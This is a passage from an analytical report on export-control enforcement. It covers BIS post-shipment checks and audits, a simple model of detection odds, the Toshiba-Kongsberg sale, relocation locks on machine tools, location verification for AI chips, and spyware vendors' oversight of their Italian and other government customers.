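BIS had received similar criticism before. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Lack of Defined Processes and Procedures Impede Efforts to Monitor End-Use Check* (2020) found that specialists used different methods to choose what to check and did not reliably record their reasons. It also found 27 checks that BIS had carried out but never closed. Two of them concerned exports from 2010 and 2011, although the government generally has only five years to bring a case. BIS agreed to write standard procedures, but the guides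 it produced explained how to enter data in the case system and had too little detail to help anyone choose a risky shipment.

A further audit in June 2026 covered China and Hong Kong. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), 99 of the 642 post-shipment verifications that BIS approved between fiscal 2020 and 2024 were still open. Officers had never carried out 23 of them, and half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, partly because the case system cannot send reminders.

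### The bureau's reply

BIS accepted four of the six recommendations in the May audit and resisted the other two. The four it accepted called for written procedures, training, a systematic way of choosing targets, and confirmation by supervisors that follow-up has happened.

One recommendation was to study the cost of replacing manual searches with automated tools. BIS called the study redundant because it was already working on such tools and would introduce them as funding allowed. The auditors accepted this and count the recommendation as implemented, which seems generous because the tools still depend on funding.

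The other recommendation was to work out how many high-risk shipments BIS needs to check. BIS replied that the number depends on the administration's changing priorities and on where its officers can get access. It also argued that an arbitrary target would push staff to rush. The auditors pointed out that BIS already sets targets for checks in its annual performance plan, and asked it to reconsider.

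BIS also disputed the significance of one of the audit's main figures, that it checks less than 1% of exported items each year. It said that most American exports are outside its jurisdiction and that many others, such as farm produce, hardly need a security inspection. This objection is fair, because the useful figure would be the share of risky shipments that BIS checks, which the audit does not include.

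Finally, the bureau said in its defence that it lacked staff. During the audit period, it had 11 export control officers and one analyst posted in ten locations abroad. Its investigators are also stretched. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) put the average load at 26 cases and 19 leads per agent. Congress has since given BIS an extra $44 million for enforcement in fiscal 2026, and BIS has asked for another $215 million for 2027, which would more than double the enforcement team, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). It is harder to say how many people the bureau needs, since GAO found in 2025 that it had no long-term workforce plan and had last done any bureau-wide planning in 2016.

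### Why the checks give no overall diversion rate

In its reply, BIS argued that the checks work because almost 20% of those aimed at Russia and Belarus were "non-favorable". That figure combines 38 unfavourable checks with 94 unverified ones. Only the 38, or 5.6% of the total, found signs of a violation. If every unverified company was hiding a violation and every favourable rating was right, the share of violations among the checked shipments would be 19.5%.

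As with Blue Lantern, specialists choose shipments that look suspicious, so neither percentage is an overall diversion rate. If specialists flagged 100 of 1,000 shipments as risky and buyers diverted 20 of those 100, checks on the flagged shipments would suggest a diversion rate of 20%. With the same check results, the overall rate would be 2.9% if buyers also diverted nine of the other 900 shipments, or 11% if the specialists were poor at spotting trouble and buyers diverted 90 of the 900.

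Statisticians can hardly correct for bias in this sample, because they would need to know how it was chosen, and the specialists used different methods and kept no records of their analysis. Unfavourable results rose from two of 174 checks in fiscal 2022 to 36 of 502 in fiscal 2023, but it is unclear whether this reflects worse behaviour or better targeting. The number of checks also depends on the definition. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations counted 1,304 checks related to Russian diversion in the same two years, nearly twice the auditors' figure.

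GAO warned as early as 2004, in a report on missile and drone technology, that officials had made too few checks to determine "the nature and extent of compliance" with licence conditions. BIS could estimate the compliance rate by inspecting a small random sample of controlled shipments alongside its targeted ones. Most of those visits would probably find no violations, so they would be hard to justify for a bureau with so few officers. A law passed in 2025 requires BIS to report to Congress each year on its end-use checks, according to Akin's *Department Of Commerce Required To Annually Report Export Licensing Information To Congress* (2025). But BIS can't calculate a compliance rate from yearly totals of targeted checks.

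Investigators have repeatedly found chips from the American companies AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments in Russian weapons in Ukraine, which is some of the best evidence that goods get around the controls. Senate staff found that these companies' combined exports to Armenia, where some firms were suspected of supplying Russia, were nearly 12 times greater in 2023 than in 2021. BIS made five checks in Armenia in fiscal 2022 and 2023, and none in neighbouring Georgia, which was under similar suspicion.

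### The odds of catching a diverter

A simple calculation shows what checks on this scale can achieve. Suppose BIS checks a share *c* of all shipments, and a check on a diverted shipment exposes the diversion with probability *d*. Each diverted shipment then gives the company away with probability *cd* and gets through with probability 1 − *cd*. If the company diverts *n* shipments, and the outcome for one has no bearing on the others, all of them get through with probability (1 − *cd*)^*n*. The chance that BIS catches the company at least once is therefore:

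1 − (1 − *cd*)^*n*

If *c* is 0.01, *d* is 0.5 and *n* is 20, BIS has a 0.5% chance of catching each diverted shipment and about a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.995²⁰) of catching the company at least once. The company would have to divert 139 shipments before that chance passed 50%. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured *d*.

The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions, always for 20 diverted shipments.

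| Assumption | *c* | *d* | Chance of at least one catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1% | 50% | 9.5% |
| Every check exposes diversion | 1% | 100% | 18.2% |
| Twice as many checks, each half as effective | 2% | 25% | 9.5% |
| Same number of checks, better targeting | 10% | 50% | 64.2% |
| Highest yearly share for China and Hong Kong | 0.0125% | 50% | 0.12% |

The last row uses a real figure for *c*. In the June audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General calculated that BIS selected between 0.0031% and 0.0125% of exports to China and Hong Kong for verification each year, about a hundredth or less of the 1% in the example. The resulting chance of 0.12%, or one in 800, is probably too pessimistic, because the export totals include many harmless goods and specialists try to pick the dangerous ones.

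Better targeting has by far the largest effect. The fourth row shows the case where specialists can pick out a tenth of all shipments that contains every diverted one, and spend all their checks there. The chance of catching the company rises from under 10% to 64% with the same number of visits. Perfect inspections with the old targeting would raise it only to 18%. The gain depends on the specialists being right. If only half of the company's shipments fall into the flagged tenth, the chance drops to 40%. If the company has learned what the specialists look for and keeps its shipments out of that tenth, the chance is zero.

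The third row partly supports the bureau's complaint about targets. Doubling the number of checks achieves nothing if rushing makes each one half as effective. But the auditors asked for an assessment of how many checks would be enough, and BIS could account for the effect of rushing in that assessment.

GAO's 2004 report suggests that *d* can be low. GAO reviewed 428 post-shipment checks from fiscal 2000 to 2002 in countries such as China, India and Russia. In 62 of them, agents gave a favourable rating without seeing the item. They made 104 of the checks at the importer's office when somebody else was using the goods. At one Russian importer of thermal cameras, all but one of the cameras were out in the field, and the agents took the company's word for how it was using them. GAO also contacted 25 companies that had received checks. Nine said officials had not asked about licence conditions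 or tried to verify them, and only five had a copy of the conditions. These findings are more than 20 years old, and the department agreed at the time to improve its training.

For a purpose violation, *d* is likely to be lower still, because a machine's owner can go back to making forbidden parts as soon as the officer leaves. Checking more shipments doesn't solve this. An AI company whose filters scan all its customers' traffic has a *c* close to 1, so its chances of catching misuse depend almost entirely on *d*.

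The formula also overstates the chance of a catch if some diverters are better at deception than others. Suppose half of them can fool any officer and the other half can fool none. The average *d* is still 0.5, and over 20 shipments the average chance of a catch is 9.1%, close to the original result. Over 500 shipments, though, the formula gives 92%, while the real average cannot exceed 50%.

Larger penalties can make diversion not worth the risk, even though they don't directly make BIS more likely to catch anyone. Suppose the 20 shipments are worth $1 million in total and BIS fines every company it catches $2 million. That is twice the value of the transactions, which was the legal maximum in February 2026, when BIS fined the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials about $252 million. With a 9.5% chance of being caught, a diverter's expected fine is $191,000, so diversion is still profitable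 on average for anyone who expects to make more than that. With the better targeting, the expected fine is $1.28 million, more than the goods are worth. With the old targeting and a fine ten times larger, it would be $1.9 million.

The $191,000 figure assumes that every violation caught leads to a fine. If only one in four did, it would be about $48,000. The proportion may have been very low in the past, since Commerce officials told GAO in 2004 that no closed enforcement case had started with a post-shipment check.

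The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counted about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. Much of the civil total came from one $95 million settlement with Cadence Design Systems, an American company that makes chip-design software. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS said that Cadence had "reason to know" that its customer was an alias of a Chinese military university on the Entity List. Fines like this may have a larger effect than their size suggests, because they give exporters, who see every order they fill, a reason to investigate their own customers.

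Fines deter front companies less, because their owners can abandon one company and register another. The owners also benefit when BIS is slow to add names to its Watch List. In the slowest case, BIS took 706 days, during which a company that orders once a month could place another 23 orders.

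## Location checks built into machine tools and AI chips

Government inspectors see only a small share of exported goods, so some manufacturers build checks into their products. Several makers of machine tools, the computer-controlled machines that cut metal parts, fit a sensor that stops the machine if somebody moves it. Some members of Congress want AI chips to report roughly where they are. Both checks are meant to catch diversion, but in one of the best-known export scandals of the Cold War, the machines went to the city named in the paperwork, and the sellers lied mainly about what the machines could do.

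### Two axes on paper, nine in the shipyard

In 1980 a Soviet trade organisation called Tekmashimport wanted machines to make ships' propellers. It approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow, which brought in Toshiba Machine, just over half owned by the electronics group Toshiba. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, agreed to supply the computers that would control the machines. According to *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989), the Soviet Union had learned from John Walker, an American who spied for it, that the US Navy could track its submarines by their propeller noise.

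The United States and its allies restricted such sales through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an informal body that agreed lists of goods to keep from Communist countries. Each member issued its own export licences, and CoCom could not punish a member that ignored its decisions.

For machine tools, the limit depended on the number of axes, which are the separate directions in which a computer can move or turn the tool or the workpiece. More axes allow a machine to cut more complicated curves, such as those of a propeller blade. CoCom members could not sell the Soviet Union a machine with three or more independent axes, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), which compares the paperwork with the equipment:

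| Contract | What the companies declared | What they supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Four Toshiba machines, 1981 | Model TDP 70/110, with two axes, to improve the electricity supply in Leningrad | Model MBP-110, with nine axes, able to shape propellers 30 feet across |
| Kongsberg NC-2000 controllers, 1981 | Controllers for a less capable machine | Controllers for the nine-axis machines, with propeller design software |
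| Four more Toshiba machines, 1983 | Drilling machines | Propeller milling machines with five axes |

The first four machines were each two storeys high and weighed more than 220 tonnes. Japan's trade ministry licensed them based on the application. Wrubel notes that the model named in the application did not appear in Toshiba Machine's sales brochures, but no official questioned this or noticed that the company had shipped a different machine.

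The nine axes were a latent capability only from the governments' point of view. The buyer had asked for them and the seller had agreed to supply them, so nobody needed to unlock anything after delivery.

The sellers could also see where the machines ended up. Engineers from Japan and Norway made six trips to the Soviet Union over 18 months to install the first four. Kazuo Kumagai, who ran Wako Koeki's Moscow office, went along as an interpreter and saw two of them installed at the Baltic Shipyard in Leningrad, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan disputes US view of damage done by Toshiba sale*. Few inspectors get that much access to a buyer's premises, but it did nothing to enforce the rules because the people who had it were helping to break them. The Christian Science Monitor reported that an inquiry commissioned by Toshiba later found that Toshiba Machine's most senior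 managers had authorised the sales.

### How the sale came out

Japanese officials credited an insider with exposing the sale. According to Wrubel, they said that Kumagai threatened in December 1985 to reveal it unless somebody paid him, and wrote to CoCom when nobody did. Pentagon officials maintained that they had discovered the sale from a series of clues. The two accounts are compatible, and King's College London suggests that the exposure may have had more than one cause.

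Even with good information, the United States took about a year to get Japan to admit the violation. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), by a CIA officer whose name the agency has withheld, gives a chronology. Washington first raised the matter with Tokyo in 1986, and Japan denied it. In December a senior Pentagon official tried again with better intelligence, but Japan rejected the complaint, citing information from Toshiba. Japan opened an investigation only after American newspapers covered the story in spring 1987, and admitted the violation later that year. Toshiba Machine's employees had meanwhile filed more false reports with the government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*.

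Japan, Norway and the United States penalized the sellers. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year, which King's College London values at more than $100 million, and executives resigned at both Toshiba Machine and its parent company. In 1988, a Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives, but only over parts and software supplied after the original sale. The three-year limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had passed by the time of the arrests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager, and the US Congress imposed trade sanctions on both firms.

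Norway stopped all support for the equipment, and Japan banned Toshiba Machine from supplying spare parts or repairs, but neither step brought the machines back. Losing support can eventually cripple a complicated machine, but the Soviets seem to have prepared for this. Kumagai said their technicians watched the installation each day and repeated the work nearby at night.

### Did the machines make submarines quieter?

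A Pentagon source told The Christian Science Monitor that, according to a secret US assessment, the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development. The source said the United States would have to spend $25–30 billion over 15 to 20 years to offset that gain. Other estimates of the damage ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, according to King's College London. Such a wide range suggests that nobody had a reliable way of calculating the damage.

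The main problem with the Pentagon's view is timing. Japanese defence experts pointed out that Soviet submarines had been getting quieter since about 1980, before the first machine arrived. Norman Polmar, an American naval analyst, thought it "highly unlikely" that the machines had helped quieten the newest classes, Sierra and Akula, which the Soviet Union had launched by mid-1984. According to Kumagai, the machines were not fully ready until that autumn. The Soviet navy had also mounted engines on vibration-absorbing supports and reduced the noise of water flowing through pumps and around the hull.

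It is also unclear which machines made submarine propellers. The Baltic Shipyard built only surface ships, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Kumagai believed that the other two nine-axis machines went to a nearby yard that did build submarines. King's College London places all four at the Baltic yard but says their whereabouts were later disputed. Wrubel reports that US officials came to think the five-axis machines from the second sale had made the propellers.

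Toshiba argued that its workers had seen similar French machines already installed in 1983. US officials replied that the submarines became quiet only after Toshiba's machines arrived, which is hard to reconcile with the launch dates. Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts. Toshiba was trying to keep $2.3 billion of American business, and the CIA officer recalled that many people in the Defense Department used and leaked the agency's findings to argue for more spending on submarines.

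The machines probably did little to improve the submarines already at sea in the mid-1980s. But Polmar expected the machines to cause "lots of problems" in the long run by letting Soviet yards make good propellers faster and more cheaply.

### Machines that stop when somebody moves them

Japanese machine-tool makers may now require buyers to sign a promise to use the machine only for civil purposes and to ask before reselling it. *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024), a notice from the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association (JMTBA), also describes a detector on some machines that stops them from operating after strong vibration or a change of location. JMTBA tells owners to contact the supplier before they move the machine, even when they are evacuating it from a disaster or going bankrupt.

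The owner then needs the manufacturer's help to restart it. At Mazak, another Japanese maker, the owner has to get a new code, according to American Machinist's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance*. Mazak's American president acknowledged that the detectors might deter some customers.

The German-Japanese company DMG Mori requires a visit. DMG Mori's *Export Control* sets out the procedure:

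1. Before installation, export-control staff register the GPS position of the approved site and the name of the employee who will go there.
2. The employee takes a new GPS reading at the site.
3. If the two positions match, the company unlocks the machine.
4. If somebody later moves the machine without permission, it shuts down and stays off until a company technician releases it at the new site.

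A failed check therefore makes the machine unusable until the manufacturer approves its new location, without any action by the government. A smuggled machine without a detector works until somebody finds it. The visit also lets the company see who is using the machine. The system still depends on honest staff. StateWatch, a Ukrainian investigative group, reports that an internal inquiry at DMG Mori found former employees of three Russian entities had sold 122 units without management's approval.

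There is little public evidence of how well the locks work. Machines from DMG Mori's Polish factory reached Russia during the war. Ukrainska Pravda's *Machine tools for war* (2026) traced at least $1.2 million worth in customs data up to November 2024, some of it sent through Turkish dealers. The last shipment went to a firm outside Moscow that had two employees and claimed to make wooden corks. DMG Mori told the reporters that it had fitted the lock to every new machine worldwide since January 2024, and that it could not trace or control older machines without one.

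The cork firm's machine dated from 2017, so it may well have had no lock and is not evidence that anybody has defeated one. A Turkish dealer told a reporter posing as a buyer for Russia's arms industry that new DMG Mori machines would be difficult to supply but still possible, and that it had been done before. The difficulty could come from the lock or from tighter sales checks. Comparing how many locked and unlocked machines turn up in Russia would be a better test, but nobody has published those figures.

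Tsugami, a Japanese maker of precision lathes, could not remotely disable machines that had been diverted to Russia. *Japan says Russian military obtained banned machine tools via Chinese firms* (Prots, 2025) reports that Japan's economy ministry began investigating after a warning from Ukraine. In 2025 the ministry found that more than 300 Tsugami machines had gone missing after their sale to seven Chinese companies. Investigators had traced about 30 of them to Russia. Because Tsugami could not disable the machines, the ministry ordered it to drop the dealers and stop supporting its machines in Russia. StateWatch found that Russia imported more than $62 million of Tsugami lathes and components in 2024 alone, so the known cases may be a small part of the trade.

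A relocation detector would not have stopped the Toshiba sale, because the company's own engineers installed the machines where the buyer wanted them. It also does not detect a change in what a factory makes. Ukrainian military intelligence says that UEC Saturn, a Russian maker of engines for cruise missiles and military aircraft, uses at least 36 DMG Mori machines. A machine with a relocation detector would keep working if an approved factory bought it to make civilian turbines and later switched to missile engines.

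### How AI chips reach China

The United States restricts sales of its most powerful AI chips to China, and smuggling them has become a large business. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced the results of Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into a smuggling network. The network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips made by Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. A Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty. Prosecutors alleged that others in the network used straw buyers, who said the chips were for customers in the United States or in permitted countries, and that workers in US warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with labels for an invented brand.

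In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders, over an alleged scheme to send servers to China through a company in South-East Asia. The company had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Prosecutors alleged that the defendants set out dummy servers for inspectors to find while the real ones were in China. If that is true, it shows how a buyer can deceive inspectors who only count boxes and read labels.

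Prosecutors have published more about how the smugglers hid the chips than about how investigators found them. But according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), US authorities secretly put tracking devices in some shipments they considered at high risk of diversion. These devices can show where a shipment went only if officials already suspected it.

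Smugglers can also obtain chips before they become finished products, which a tracker in an American server would not detect. The Chinese technology company Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

### Measuring distance by delay

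Location verification would extend the check from a few suspect shipments to every chip. GPS is a poor fit because its signals are weak inside a data centre and an owner can feed a receiver false ones. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a think-tank study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, rates timed messages as the most promising method.

A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result. The signature shows which chip has replied, and the landmark measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. If the round trip takes time *t* and light travels at speed *v*, the distance *D* satisfies:

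*D* ≤ *vt* / 2

The division by two is there because the signal has to travel both ways.

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Singapore and replies to a landmark there in 4 milliseconds. Light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum, so the signal travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, and the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A reply from the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 13 milliseconds, so the chip is not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. In practice the limit is tighter, since light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum.

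A slow reply narrows down the chip's location much less. If the chip takes 25 milliseconds to reply, it could be anywhere within 3,750 kilometres of the landmark, including Hainan. It could also be close by, since a busy network can easily cause such a delay. The landmark can repeat the test and keep the fastest result, because congestion can only make a chip look farther away than it is. Several landmarks can narrow the area further, enough to show whether a chip is still in the country it was exported to, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*.

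The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so a chip there would have to reply in under a millisecond to prove it had not crossed the border. That leaves very little time for network equipment to pass the signal along and for the chip to compute its signature.

A smuggler in China cannot make a reply arrive early, but could try to copy the chip's key to a computer near the landmark. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the chip, where it is very small and difficult to remove. AI Frontiers adds that the need for specialised tools to remove it might not deter a determined attacker. A dummy server without the key would fail this check, though it can fool a visiting inspector.

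The earlier calculation for dual-use exports shows why location checks appeal to people who want stricter enforcement. In its starting case, a company that diverted 20 shipments had a 9.5% chance of being caught. If every shipment contained chips that reported their location, and those reports exposed only one diversion in ten, the chance would be 88%. This assumes that the checks fail independently of one another. If a smuggler found a reliable way to fake the reports, all 20 shipments could get through.

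### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require high-performance AI chips to have security mechanisms before export, and CSIS lists periodic location checks as one possible mechanism. Exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. The bill was still a proposal in April 2026, when Shao (2026) criticised it in *Chip Wall* but allowed that it might be well-intentioned. If it has not passed before the new Congress sits in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

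In December 2025 Nvidia described software it had developed that data-centre operators can choose to install to monitor their chips, including where they are. Operators could use it to find missing equipment or reassure a supplier, but smugglers would not install it. The software could help catch them only if sellers or governments made regular reports a condition of sale and treated missing reports as a warning sign.

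Such reporting would still be weaker than the lock on a machine tool, because a chip can keep working after it stops reporting. Somebody then has to find out whether it is in China, switched off, broken or on a network with no outside connection. Engineers could make a chip refuse to run without a recent location check, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* says that mature methods can already restrict where a chip is used. But a fault in such a lock could shut down a legitimate data centre, and foreign buyers would have to accept that an American company could switch off their computers.

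### Privacy, security and cost

Opponents compare location verification to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip the US government promoted in the 1990s that would have let officials decode private communications. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that the software for timed checks could not read a customer's data or monitor what the chip was computing. It adds that companies would run the process themselves and notify the government only after confirming a diversion.

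This addresses the fear of eavesdropping well, but it protects commercial secrecy less fully, since regular replies from identifiable chips would show the chip company how much equipment each customer had and roughly where. Leaving the process to companies also creates a risk that they will hide what they know. Toshiba Machine knew everything about its sale and lied to its government for years. A chip company has less reason to cover for a smuggler who deceived it, but it may be slow to confirm that a large customer has diverted chips.

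The security objection is that any new channel into a chip gives attackers something to exploit. Nvidia has said its chips should have no hidden back doors or kill switches, and in July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in a chip designed for the Chinese market. The objection is much stronger against a remote lock than against a timed reply. Software that can only sign a number and send it back gives an attacker little to exploit, although its designers could still make mistakes. The distinction may matter less for sales, because a buyer who distrusts the United States may not believe the software is that limited.

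IAPS concludes that a software-only system seems feasible and relatively cheap in the near future, and CAIS Action Fund says that an update could add it to chips. These judgements cover the technology, but somebody would also have to run landmarks close to the data centres and follow up suspicious results. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the Bureau of Industry and Security as extremely short of resources, and the bureau has been slow to follow up its inspections. Thousands of automatic alerts would help it choose whom to visit, but would not speed up the follow-up to those visits.

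### Renting a chip from abroad

Data-centre companies rent out computing power over the internet, so an AI chip in an approved building in Malaysia can train a model for a company in Beijing. The chip would pass every location check because it never moved.

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding data for training an AI model, and that their company had rented servers with Nvidia chips in a data centre there. Renting chips this way can be legal because the export rules mainly cover who receives the hardware. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let the government control remote access as well.

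The data-centre company is best placed to notice when renting does break a rule or a contract. It knows who pays the bill and how many chips each customer uses, and a large training run ties up thousands of chips for weeks. But it may not know who is behind a front company or what the finished model is for. Finding out could mean looking at the customer's data and programs, which supporters of location verification promise not to do.

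The problem is plainer still when the US government approves a sale to China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to consider licences for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case, having previously presumed that it would refuse them. The rule set several conditions:

- The Chinese buyer must have adequate security procedures and must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.
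- The chips must not go to military or intelligence users.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export to confirm what they can do.
- The total computing power shipped to China must not exceed half of what the seller has supplied to American customers in the same product.

The laboratory test addresses the Toshiba problem, since an outside body checks the product against its description before it leaves. Officials can also use sales records to check compliance with the volume limit. The conditions on military use and remote access are much harder to verify. A location check can confirm that the chips are in the approved data centre in China, but US officials would depend on the buyer's records to learn who was using them.

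## Spyware sellers and their government customers

Companies that sell spyware, software that secretly copies messages and other data from a phone, also depend on their buyers' records to learn how the product is used. They sell to governments under contracts that limit whom the customer may target. A spyware company can end a customer's service if it learns of misuse, whereas the United States could not take back its jeeps from Guatemala. In 2025 a dispute between the Israeli company Paragon Solutions and Italy's intelligence agencies tested that power.

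### Paragon's contracts with Italy

Paragon sells its spyware, Graphite, to public bodies in states that it judges able to guarantee human rights. Italy's domestic intelligence agency, AISI, began working with Paragon in 2023, and the foreign agency, AISE, signed a contract that December. The main public account of the terms is *Relazione sull’utilizzo dello spyware « Graphite » da parte dei servizi di informazione* (2025), by COPASIR, the Italian parliament's intelligence oversight committee. The contracts banned use against journalists and human rights activists, and against devices or targets from certain countries.

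The licence also seems to have barred the agencies from switching on a phone's microphone or camera, or copying its photo gallery. Predator, a rival product, can activate both microphone and camera, according to *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026). These may therefore have been latent capabilities in Graphite, but the committee had no detailed technical description of the software.

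Each operator has to sign in, and every use of Graphite leaves entries in two records. A database holds the material copied from the phone. The customer can delete this material, and Paragon cannot open it. An audit register lists every operation and every access to the system, including Paragon's maintenance access, and the customer cannot erase it. Both records are on the customer's premises, so the register is held by the people whose conduct it was supposed to limit. Paragon told the committee that it does not know whom its customers target.

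### Who was targeted

The first warning came from WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. Its security team noticed suspicious activity in October 2024 and shut the attackers out on 17 December. On 31 January 2025, WhatsApp alerted the users it believed Graphite customers had targeted. There were about 90 worldwide, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2025), and seven were in Italy.

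One of the seven was Francesco Cancellato, editor of the news site Fanpage. In 2024 a Fanpage journalist went undercover in the youth wing of Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's party and recorded fascist songs and salutes, according to the Reuters Institute's *Two Italian journalists’ phones were infiltrated with spyware*. Two others were Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia, founders of Mediterranea Saving Humans, which rescues migrants at sea. On 5 February the Italian government denied any involvement.

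Citizen Lab, a research laboratory at the University of Toronto, examined the phones of people who asked for help. In March 2025 it reported traces of Graphite on Casarini's and Caccia's phones. In April Apple warned another group of users, and in June Citizen Lab's *Graphite Caught* (2025) confirmed infections on the iPhones of two journalists. One was Ciro Pellegrino, who runs Fanpage's Naples newsroom, and the other chose to stay anonymous. According to All Global News' *Journalists Hacked with Paragon Spyware*, the same Paragon customer had targeted both. Infosecurity Magazine's *European Journalists Targeted by Paragon Spyware, Citizen Lab Confirms* reported that Citizen Lab had also examined Cancellato's Android phone but could not confirm an infection.

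COPASIR's report, published a week before Citizen Lab's June findings, confirmed that the intelligence services had monitored Casarini and Caccia, and that an undersecretary in Meloni's office had authorised the use of Graphite on 5 September 2024. This is hard to reconcile with the government's denial in February. The dates are also odd, because the report says the operation had ended in May 2024.

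The committee concluded that the surveillance was legal. It also recorded the argument that the agencies had kept to their contracts because they had targeted the two men over possible links to irregular immigration, not as human rights activists. On that reading, the ban protects very few people, since a government can nearly always name another reason for watching an activist.

The committee went further in investigating Cancellato's case than most parliamentary inquiries can. On 7 May 2025 its members visited both agencies, searched Graphite's database and audit register for his phone number, and found nothing. The authorisation files contained no request to monitor him either. The committee concluded that Italian intelligence had not used Graphite against him, but noted that nothing prevented Paragon's foreign customers from targeting Italian numbers.

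### Two accounts of the break

Paragon says it ended the relationship. Press reports on 6 February 2025 said it had cut Italy off. In June, the company explained why to the Israeli newspaper Haaretz. According to LaPresse (2025), Paragon said it had offered the government and parliament a way to check whether anyone had used its systems against Cancellato, and had cancelled the contracts when the authorities decided not to proceed. Ynet's *Paragon spyware scandal deepens as Italy faces cover-up allegations* describes the offer as software that would search for his number in the security databases that used Graphite.

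The Italian account is different. On 12 February the government told parliament that nobody had terminated any contract. According to COPASIR, Paragon and the two agencies agreed two days later not to use Graphite on new targets while the committee investigated. COPASIR reported that a decision to end the contract followed, but did not say who made it.

According to TechCrunch's *Paragon says it canceled contracts with Italy*, unnamed Italian sources told reporters that the government body overseeing the agencies had refused Paragon's check because it would have exposed confidential data to a private foreign company. They also feared for the agencies' reputation among their foreign counterparts. These are serious reasons, and almost any intelligence service could give them, so a seller that needs the customer's consent to read the log should expect refusals in the cases that matter most.

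It is also unclear how much Paragon's check would have added, since the committee searched the agencies' systems itself. Paragon might have been better than the committee at spotting tampering. But if a foreign customer was responsible, the evidence would be on that customer's servers, and only Paragon had the full list of customers to ask.

### Three phones in one night

Italian prosecutors later appointed experts to examine the phones of seven people, including Cancellato, Pellegrino, Casarini and Caccia, according to Cronache della Campania's *Paragon case* (2026). The experts found traces consistent with Graphite on three Android phones, those of Cancellato, Casarini and Caccia. Particle.news' *Forensic Report Finds Three Phones Hit in Single Night* puts the infections at 01:17, 02:20 and 03:43 on 14 December 2024, three days before WhatsApp blocked the attackers.

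The timing suggests that the three men were targeted in a single campaign, and Italy had already acknowledged using Graphite against two of them. But the investigators inspected AISI's logs and found no link to Cancellato. In March 2026 the prosecutors confirmed that he had been hacked, according to Citizen Lab's *Italian Prosecutors Confirm Journalist Was Hacked with Paragon Spyware* (2026), but they have not yet established who hacked him.

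Paragon could help narrow this down. In June 2025 it said it was ready to cooperate with any investigation if the Italian authorities made an official request. *Spyware Graphite, Paragon non risponde alla magistratura italiana* (Violante, 2026) reports that a year later the company had still not answered the requests Italian magistrates had sent to Israel. COPASIR has continued to ask about other journalists and some well-known figures in Italian finance. Its annual report, quoted in Dagospia's *Chi ha spiato giornalisti, attivisti e manager* (2026), relays the government's assurance that the services acted lawfully.

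### NSO Group's investigations

NSO Group, another Israeli company, makes the Pegasus spyware and has published more than Paragon about how it deals with misuse. An early *Transparency and Responsibility Report* listed NSO's options when a customer acts in bad faith, up to "completely ending a customer's access to our systems". In its report on 2022 and 2023, NSO said it had suspended or terminated six government customers. In 2024, by its own account, it opened three investigations, dropped one customer, and required another to accept human rights training and closer monitoring. It also said it turned down more than $20 million of new business that year over human rights concerns.

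NSO named none of these customers, so outsiders can't check whether it chose the right ones. Its report on 2025 omits how many customers it rejected, investigated, suspended or terminated, according to *Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026). NSO published the report while trying to enter the American market.

NSO says that it cannot routinely see whom its customers target. In 2021, when news organisations jointly published an investigation into its Pegasus spyware, the company said that customers must hand over this information if NSO opens an inquiry. NSO can therefore get it only if it has a reason to ask and the customer complies.

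### What WhatsApp's lawsuit established

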